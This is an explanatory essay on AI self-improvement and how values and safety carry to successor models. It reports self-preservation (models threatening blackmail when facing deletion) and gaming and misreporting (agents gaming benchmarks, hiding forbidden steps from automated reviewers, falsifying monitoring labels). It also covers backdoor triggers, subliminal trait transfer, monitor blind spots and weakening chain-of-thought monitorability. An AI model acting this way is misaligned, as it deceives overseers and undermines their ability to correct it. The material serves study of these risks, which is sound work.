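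Steunebrink relies on teachers to catch such changes. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, describes a growth period in which mistakes still do little harm. Researchers test what the system has understood, and then move on, teach it again or redesign it. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber concede that careful programming can't stop a sophisticated system from getting around its built-in drives, for example by altering its own hardware. The tests are meant to show whether the system understands its constraints and has come to value them. Safety under the trial rule therefore depends on how well people can test for values, which is difficult with an opaque system.

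### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which improves coding agents by rewriting the program around a language model without changing the model's weights. It accepts a proposed change if the result on a benchmark is good enough, without requiring a proof.

The DGM keeps an archive of agents instead of only the latest one. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes a typical round:

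1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the log of the failure and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well. Its results decide whether it joins the archive.

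A parent's chance of selection is proportional to σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*), where *s* is its score, *c* is its number of children, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is about a tenth as likely to be selected. Once the stronger agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1. Weaker agents therefore still have a chance of being selected, which is useful because an unpromising change sometimes leads to a better one.

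On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the DGM's best score rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds. When it had no archive of earlier agents and always edited the latest working one, the score never exceeded 23.3%. When the original agent did all the editing, the best score was 39%. The DGM's creators ran the agents in isolated environments under human supervision. They reported that an agent could raise its score by gaming a test instead of solving the intended problem.

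### Does feedback direct the edits?

A rising score could mean that the DGM learns from its failures, or that its edits help or hurt by chance and selection keeps the ones that help. In October 2026, He tested this using the DGM's public logs. The DGM picks one of the parent's failures at random to prompt each edit, so an edit that responds to that failure should repair it more often than the parent's other failures.

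Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, while about 16 would be expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the feedback had raised the repair rate by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected it with 89% probability.

The feedback may still have been useful. A change that helps equally with every failure wouldn't show up in this comparison, and the reasoning model had instructions to propose general improvements. For instance, in response to each of three different failures, it proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

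But selection could explain the gains without any such insight. A typical edit in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a simulation by He, edits made no difference on average, but some happened to be better than others, and the DGM's rules chose among them. The median best score across the simulated runs was 51%, almost exactly the real result. Self-editing did have one clear advantage. It produced a working agent in 49% of attempts, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing.

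He also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer questions using a short page of instructions, then revise the page after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. This time the edits clearly responded to the feedback, repairing the failure shown in 52% of cases and the other failures in 27%. Yet the overall score fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions also made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. More than half of these new errors were errors of form, such as reaching the length limit before giving an answer. The model had often rewritten the line that kept its answers short and in the right format.

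When He planted wrong rules in the instructions, the revisions raised the score by 5 points on average, because correcting one rule could repair many failures. One planted rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Another was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions that followed failures from the second rule removed its effect. In six of them, the model's explanation for the failure was that it had not followed the rule, although it had. A system that misdiagnoses its own failure can therefore keep the rule that caused it.

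A second study prevented the model from changing the answer format and measured the results on new questions. Revising sound instructions now lowered the score by a point or less, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Showing Qwen3-4B the failure itself, rather than a similar one, made it 20 percentage points more likely to fix that failure. Another small model, Phi-4-mini, improved by 7 points, which could be due to chance. Over longer runs, three editing methods each raised the score by 13 to 15 points where a planted rule caused many errors, but by almost nothing where the instructions were sound.

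If selection does much of the work, the test that decides which changes survive matters even more.

### Spreading an error budget

Each test is another chance to accept a bad change by luck. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of approving a useless change, and a system tries 20 useless changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of accepting at least one is 64%. For 100 useless changes, it is over 99%.

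Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of error over the system's whole life. They set a total budget, such as 5%, and give each test a share of it. One suitable schedule gives test number *k* an error rate of

0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), most of the terms cancel when we add them up. The first *n* tests use 0.05 × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)) of the budget, which is 4.8% for 20 tests and always less than 5%. The chance that at least one error happens is never more than the sum of the chances of each, even if the tests aren't independent. So the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is at most 5%, however many changes the system tries.

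This works only with fresh evidence. The system may search for a promising change by any method. Before it sees the test results, it must freeze the new version, the current version and the scoring rule, and set aside the test's share of the error budget. Failed tests use up their share too. If every test uses the same scoring rule, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's true score never falls.

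Later tests have to be stricter, but the number of comparisons they need grows slowly. For one of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe, about 59,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 2 percentage points, if it is the first change tested. For the hundredth change, about 126,000 are enough. But if the strength of the evidence available to each test is limited, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even over an endless run, so the system has to gather more and more evidence per test to keep improving.

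Wu and colleagues applied the rule to an image classifier, drawing 25,000 fresh samples for each test. In the first test, the new version alone was right on 3,941 samples and the old version alone on 954, so the system accepted the change. The next change had looked 0.4 points better during development, but on the fresh samples the new version alone was right on 401 and the current version alone on 405, so the system rejected the change.

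Simulations suggest that tests on fresh data are valuable, but that the lifetime budget often adds little. In 2,000 runs of a numerical task, a short screening test alone accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the budget, no run had such an error and the final result was slightly better, but this took almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test of each change, using equally fresh data, also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In other simulations, the ordinary test made an error in 3–4% of runs, and the budget cut this to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented involved changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes.

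The guarantee concerns the average score, and Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. It holds only if the system can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

### When a self-modifying learner can still generalise

Statistical guarantees can also fail if a system keeps expanding the range of rules it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, measure this range by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can fit whatever their labels. Suppose a learner labels points on a line "yes" or "no" according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. With a polynomial of degree 9, which has ten adjustable numbers, the learner can fit any labels on ten points, even labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on those ten points is therefore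 no evidence that it has learned anything.

If the learner may raise the degree whenever that improves the fit, its VC dimension can grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that learning can be guaranteed for every possible source of data exactly when the set of all rules the system could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a system that considers only one rule at a time can still end up fitting anything if its changes can take it to any rule.

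Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. The change must keep the system inside a family of rules fixed in advance, and it must reduce the measured error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1, and the measured error falls from 20% to 15%. The old version's true error is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the true error falls by at least 1 point. Because every accepted change must achieve this, a system that starts with an error of 30% can accept at most 20 changes if the best rule in the family has an error of 10%.

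The theorem establishes what a worst-case guarantee requires, but it doesn't imply that a system without a cap will fail. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, large neural networks often generalise well even when worst-case theory gives no useful guarantee. The theorem also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. The gates work only if the system can't weaken them. If it may edit a gate, each edit needs another gate, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

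### When a detected failure keeps running

All these rules apply when a system accepts a change. But a change that was safe then can become unsafe later, and detecting the problem doesn't necessarily end it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small programs that were allowed to take protected actions only with permission. The tasks involved user sessions, file access, tool approval and simulated users' consent. Language models edited the programs over many generations, mostly to make them run more efficiently, while a separate log recorded every action the programs took. A program couldn't pass by refusing everything, because it also had to complete the permitted work.

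One correct program checked permission before every action. Models editing the program reduced the computation needed by storing the answer and checking again only if the permission's version number had changed. The edited program passed all the tests. Then the researchers introduced delegated permissions, which stop being valid when somebody further up the chain withdraws the original grant. The version number doesn't change when this happens, so the edited program kept acting without permission, while the original program was still correct.

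The researchers introduced changes like this after four generations in 72 separate histories. Under the new rules, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. Ordinary editing with up-to-date tests soon repaired the unsafe programs. When the system chose programs from an archive, the outcome was different and depended on which programs it retested.

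| Programs tested again under the new rules | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Unsafe in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Only those chosen for editing | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Only those chosen to run | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 72 | 0 |

With old scores, the archive kept ranking the unsafe programs above the correct ones. The same thing happened in 48 other histories that used parts of existing self-improvement systems, including the DGM's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. After 100 rounds, 22 histories still selected an unsafe program, although each of their archives contained a correct one. Selecting by up-to-date tests removed all 22 failures on the original set of tests. Independent tests with new combinations of events still found six unsafe programs, so repeating tests doesn't make up for gaps in them.

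A failure can also persist when nothing outside the system has changed. Many systems keep the current version if they reject every proposal, which is unsafe if the current version has also failed. Starting from 42 programs that had already failed, Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that restores the original correct program. GPT-5.6 Sol's first proposals all failed in 6 of the 42 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 8. In all of those cases, keeping the current version left an unsafe program running, while restoring the original did not.

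Which version of a program the model edits can also affect whether the repair succeeds. Three weaker models tried to repair the same 42 programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they started again from the original. The difference came mostly from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired all of its programs either way.

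The system could still improve while staying safe. In the largest study, with 288 starting points and 12 generations each, both full testing from the start and returning to an earlier version that still passed the current tests led to correct programs every time. Both approaches reduced the resources needed to run the programs by more than 43% on average, not counting those used for testing. Earlier versions need to be retested because, after the rules changed, 20 of the 72 most recent programs to have passed the old tests were unsafe. If no version passes, the system has to pause.

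These conditions were favourable because the programs were short, the editing models didn't change, and people supplied both the rules and a correct program to go back to. No language model has a version that is known to be correct in this sense. Developers can replace a successor trained from scratch with an older model, but the older model may have faults of its own.

### Choosing the measure

A proof in a Gödel machine establishes that a change raises expected utility, if the machine's axioms are true. A trial shows that a change did well in the situations that came up. A statistical test limits the chance of accepting a change that doesn't improve the average score. All three assess improvement on a stated measure, so accepting a change is evidence of safety only if that measure captures safety. The permission experiments came close to having such a measure because the rules for every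 action were exact. Nobody has a comparably good measure for deception or subtle sabotage.

When safety can be measured, requiring every update to improve it may be too strict, because a faster program that is exactly as safe as the old one should pass. Developers might instead require only that safety doesn't get noticeably worse, but small losses can then add up. If each update may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, 50 updates can lower safety by 5 points without breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on this drift in medical prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep". Developers can avoid it by comparing every version with a fixed standard instead of the previous version, provided that the system can't change the standard.

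## Training values in and passing them to successors

Nobody has an exact measure of honesty or good judgment, so a program can't accept or reject changes to a model on that basis. The leading AI companies mostly take a bottom-up approach instead, in which they train a model to behave well, test whether it does, and increasingly have it help train the next one. Steunebrink's experience-based AI also put teaching ahead of proof. But it stored what it learned in small pieces that it could delete one at a time, whereas training a language model changes billions of weights together.

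### From judgments to changes in the weights

Gradient descent needs a number to lower, so developers have to turn opinions about good behaviour into numbers. One common method starts with comparisons:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another AI model picks the better one.
2. A second network, the *preference model*, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. If it gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, it is predicting that a judge would prefer the first with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Training widens the gap if the judge did prefer the first, and narrows it otherwise.
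3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the main model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

The preference model can score millions of answers that no person has read, but it is also a proxy objective and has the same problems as other proxies.

Another way to train values into a model is to start from written principles. Claude's constitution, a document from Anthropic, explains in ordinary language how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn it into training data. Claude takes a section of the constitution, invents a user with a difficult problem that the section bears on, and drafts a reply. It then rereads the conversation alongside that section and rewrites the reply to fit it better. The model in training learns to predict the rewritten reply word by word, as it once learned to predict ordinary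 text.

Both methods make the model more likely to produce text like the examples, without putting a rule into the weights. What the model does in other situations depends on how it generalises.

### Reasons and refusals

Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that a man plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair. In the other two dilemmas, the agent could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over all three.

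Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent didn't misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. Choosing the transcripts by the preference model's scores worked even less well, probably because those scores were unreliable for such situations.

They then changed how the agent in the transcripts reasoned by adding an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They used this instruction only to generate the transcripts and removed it before training. The agent still refused to misbehave, but it now tended to explain why. In another set of examples, a user rather than the agent has an ethical problem, and the user asks for advice.

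| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, agent doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, agent also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

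The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. The quality of the advice was essential. Without the step in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

Two models that both score 1% on this test can still behave very differently outside it. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar dilemmas risky because it suppresses the misbehaviour being tested but leaves most of its cause in place. Anthropic had used this kind of training on the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

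The researchers suspect that when safety training gives a model no guidance, it acts on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though few if any of the stories resembled the test. In separate runs, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

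This is good evidence that principles can carry over to new situations, but weaker evidence that the model has adopted them. Models trained on the documents still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and so did Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why their methods work. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating, and they say their audits can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some situation.

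### How far a lesson spreads

OpenAI has reported a similar result from reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data because OpenAI hadn't published its data. On one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved behaviour in areas it hadn't covered and made the model harder to corrupt with a hostile persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

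Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many sets of training data and found that several failed. They could tell which sets generalised because their tests didn't resemble the training. A developer without such tests could easily choose the wrong data.

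Bad behaviour learned in one area can also spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes but didn't warn about them. The training data didn't mention ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried.

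In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model trained on these answers didn't turn hostile elsewhere, even though they contained the same code. The difference seems to come from the character that the text implies. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes one for a teacher. Kutasov's results fit this explanation, since the model learned much less from refusals than from the reasons behind them.

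When a system writes its own training data, a fault in one area may therefore spread to others. If an AI fills its successor's coding examples with subtle shortcuts, the successor might become less honest in conversation, and a filter for hateful or violent text would not flag the examples. Tests of the successor could miss the problem too. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its other misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger.

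### Traits hidden in unrelated data

An auditor can, in principle, read the shortcuts in code. *Subliminal learning* is harder to guard against because a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that doesn't mention the trait. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the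 time, although the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A model with two weights illustrates why. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 1. The teacher is a copy whose extra training has raised *w*₂ to 2. The trait is a model's output for the input (0, 1), which equals *w*₂.

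The student is another copy of the original. It learns to imitate the teacher on one unrelated input, (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. Because both numbers in the input are 1, gradient descent raises both weights equally, until each is 1.5. The student's trait has moved halfway towards the teacher's, though the student was not trained on the input that measures it.

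Another student starts with weights of 3 and 1. Its trait also starts at 1, but its output for (1, 1) is 4, which is too high. Training lowers both weights by 0.5, and the trait falls to 0.5, further from the teacher's 2.

Imitation brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's overall, whether or not the two models started with the same weights. If they did, they differ only by what the teacher's extra training changed, so moving closer to the teacher means taking on some of that change. If they didn't, most of the difference may have nothing to do with the trait the teacher gained from that training. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks, provided the training steps are small.

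A successor that developers train from new random weights should therefore be fairly safe from this channel, though it can still learn whatever its training data openly express. A system that keeps training on its own output always shares a starting point with its teacher, so it is more exposed, and developers can't protect it by reading the data.

### Fifty generations

A model's values can erode over many generations even if each generation preserves almost all of them. Suppose a model has 1,000 good dispositions, such as admitting mistakes, and each has a 99% chance of surviving from one generation to the next. If the losses are independent and nobody corrects them, about 61% of the dispositions (0.99⁵⁰) will remain after 50 generations, and nearly 400 will be lost.

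Correcting these losses slows the decline considerably but doesn't stop it. If developers catch and repair 90% of the losses in each new generation, the net loss per generation falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 95% of the dispositions survive 50 generations. After about 500 generations, 61% survive.

Developers do better if they can also restore what earlier generations lost. Say each generation loses 1% of the dispositions it inherits but regains 20% of those that were missing. The share *p* settles where losses equal gains:

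0.01 × *p* = 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, and *p* stays there no matter how many generations follow. To restore what was lost earlier, developers need a record of what they originally wanted. A written constitution helps because its text stays the same when the model drifts, although a drifting model may start to interpret it differently.

This result holds only if the tests cover every disposition. If nobody can test for 100 of the 1,000 dispositions, the share retained among the other 900 still settles at 95%, but only about 61 of the untested ones remain after 50 generations and 37 after 100. The overall average stays high enough to hide these losses.

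Nobody has measured the 99%, and it could be far too high or too low. The dispositions are also probably not independent, because emergent misalignment shows that one training mistake can damage many of them at once. Nor are they equally important. A model that loses its willingness to accept correction may be more dangerous than one that loses a hundred other dispositions, since developers need that willingness to repair the rest.

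### Letting AI do the alignment research

If new models arrive faster than people can study them, correction may have to be partly automatic. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A strong model learns from examples labeled by a weak model, and the goal is for it to outperform this teacher. For example, the teacher might be right 60% of the time, and the strong model might reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

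Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so the comparison is somewhat biased in their favor.

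Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematical problems and 47% on coding problems. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The results didn't carry over cleanly to a commercial model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain what happened when they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines that with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right on 60% of such examples, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of

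(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%,

so the method overrules the teacher. On Anthropic's own data, however, the strong model's opinions were too faint. If it had given A a 50% chance, the answer would have been 60%, and the teacher's label would have stood. The best configuration gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues blame the simple way in which they asked for the model's opinion, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

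*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August follow-up, moved closer to ordinary safety training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to fix ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each method's score was the geometric mean, across several benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't win by fixing only the easy part. The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (cheating on the stated goal) of the gap, and also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Ideas from 28 experienced researchers did worse, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and no chance to revise.

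The same project came closer than any other to having a model align a stronger successor. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

That is an impressive result for faults that people have already defined and can measure. The experiment covered only those ten faults, and didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. As Anthropic points out, some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. An example would be a system that deceives its overseer over months while scoring well on every benchmark for deception.

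### AI auditors and the human bottleneck

The automated researchers also cheated. On the math problems in the April experiment, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model pick it, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries.

In August an AI monitor, Opus 4.8, read about 1,600 transcripts and found cheating attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code.

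The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. If Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise some trick as cheating, it may both use the trick and approve it. The April experiment gives indirect evidence that copies of a model think alike. When the researchers didn't assign different starting points, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Nine auditors with the same weights could likewise look in the same few places.

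Monitors have other weaknesses. Researchers at Anthropic built a benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, from transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems. They also described cases in which models from several developers falsified labels for AI monitoring. Training the next monitor on those labels could weaken it. Using an auditor from another company should reduce shared faults, but probably not eliminate them.

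There is too much material for people to do the auditing themselves. For most of the ten faults, the August agents proposed more than 150 methods each. Chen and colleagues made every agent write a short paper on its method before seeing the results, so that a person could follow what it had tried and why. A second monitor checked each paper against the code. This is sensible, but it still leaves most of the reading to AI.

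Human review has already become a bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. Suppose writing a change takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total time falls to 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of what it was, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if writing were instant, the speedup couldn't exceed five times while people review at the old speed. To go faster than that, a company has to review less or hand the reviewing to AI.

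Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. According to the company's own analysis, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they caused harm. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but not an adequate replacement.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

A monitor can catch more if it sees why a model acts. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In the blackmail tests, some wrote openly that they would use Kyle's affair as leverage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from the main AI companies and several other institutions, treated this as a rare opportunity because people can read such text without understanding the weights. The paper also warned that monitoring the chain of thought lets some misbehaviour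 through.

The opportunity may be temporary. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in May 2026 that existing oversight largely works well for today's systems, but depends on properties that later ones may lack. It listed more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the institute, found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Visible reasoning in particular is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

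Developers see the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This can happen even if neither company trained its models to hide anything, because a more capable model can do more of the work internally, where only interpretability tools can examine it.

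This weakens the evidence from AI-run research too. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning, but the company says this may not hold for later models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one leading model reads another's actions and reasoning. If the reasoning stops being informative, the monitor has to judge by actions alone, and a step that looks harmless may be part of a harmful plan.

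### The option to pause

Anthropic describes two ways full self-improvement could turn out. In the hopeful one, models are aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed. They might also be wise enough to stop if they can't find any. In the pessimistic one, the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control. The company adds that people may not manage to build the tools they would need to tell which is happening.

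In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In the arithmetic of generations, the good dispositions of today's models correspond to the 1,000 at the start. What happens in later generations depends on the rate of loss, the rate of repair and the size of the blind spot, and nobody knows any of the three for real models.

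This uncertainty is the best argument for being able to pause development. If a new generation arrives every few months and an audit takes a year, developers build each model on predecessors that nobody has finished checking. A pause would let auditors catch up. The ability to pause would be hard to improvise in an emergency, and having it doesn't commit anyone to using it.

Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require agreement between companies in several countries, a way to check that each had stopped, and rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. One company could pause without any agreement, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change which developer is ahead.

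Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, thinks this plan is too shallow. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that verification makes sense only if the most capable AI needs huge, easily identified computing centres. If it could run on large networks of ordinary computers, inspectors would have nothing obvious to watch. He also finds the comparison with arms control misleading, because countries would be giving up something that makes them richer as well as stronger. Anthropic itself concedes that earlier treaties took decades to build and that there isn't time for that now.

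The objection about time is strong. The objection about hardware depends on a forecast in which Goertzel has an interest, since his project, Hyperon, is meant to provide AI that runs without such centres or a central owner. The models that now help build their successors come from companies with enormous amounts of computing power, and as long as that remains true, inspectors can count the hardware. If Goertzel turns out to be right, a pause would be much harder to enforce, but so would any other rule about how people build successors. Goertzel says that Hyperon's goal system is designed to preserve its goals through repeated self-modification. That would be valuable, but Hyperon would need the same kind of evidence as any other system that changes itself.

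A pause also doesn't provide assurance by itself. Developers would have to use the time to find evidence that could justify restarting, and nobody has agreed what that evidence would be for an opaque model. If good scores on existing tests were the only criterion, a pause could end with the blind spots as large as before.

Researchers agree more about the risk than about what to do about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously, since the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them through papers on self-improvement. The interviewees were split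 on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to keep the models best at AI research increasingly to themselves. Outsiders would then know least about the models that do the bulk of the work on their successors, and a pause agreement would have to cover models that the public had never seen.
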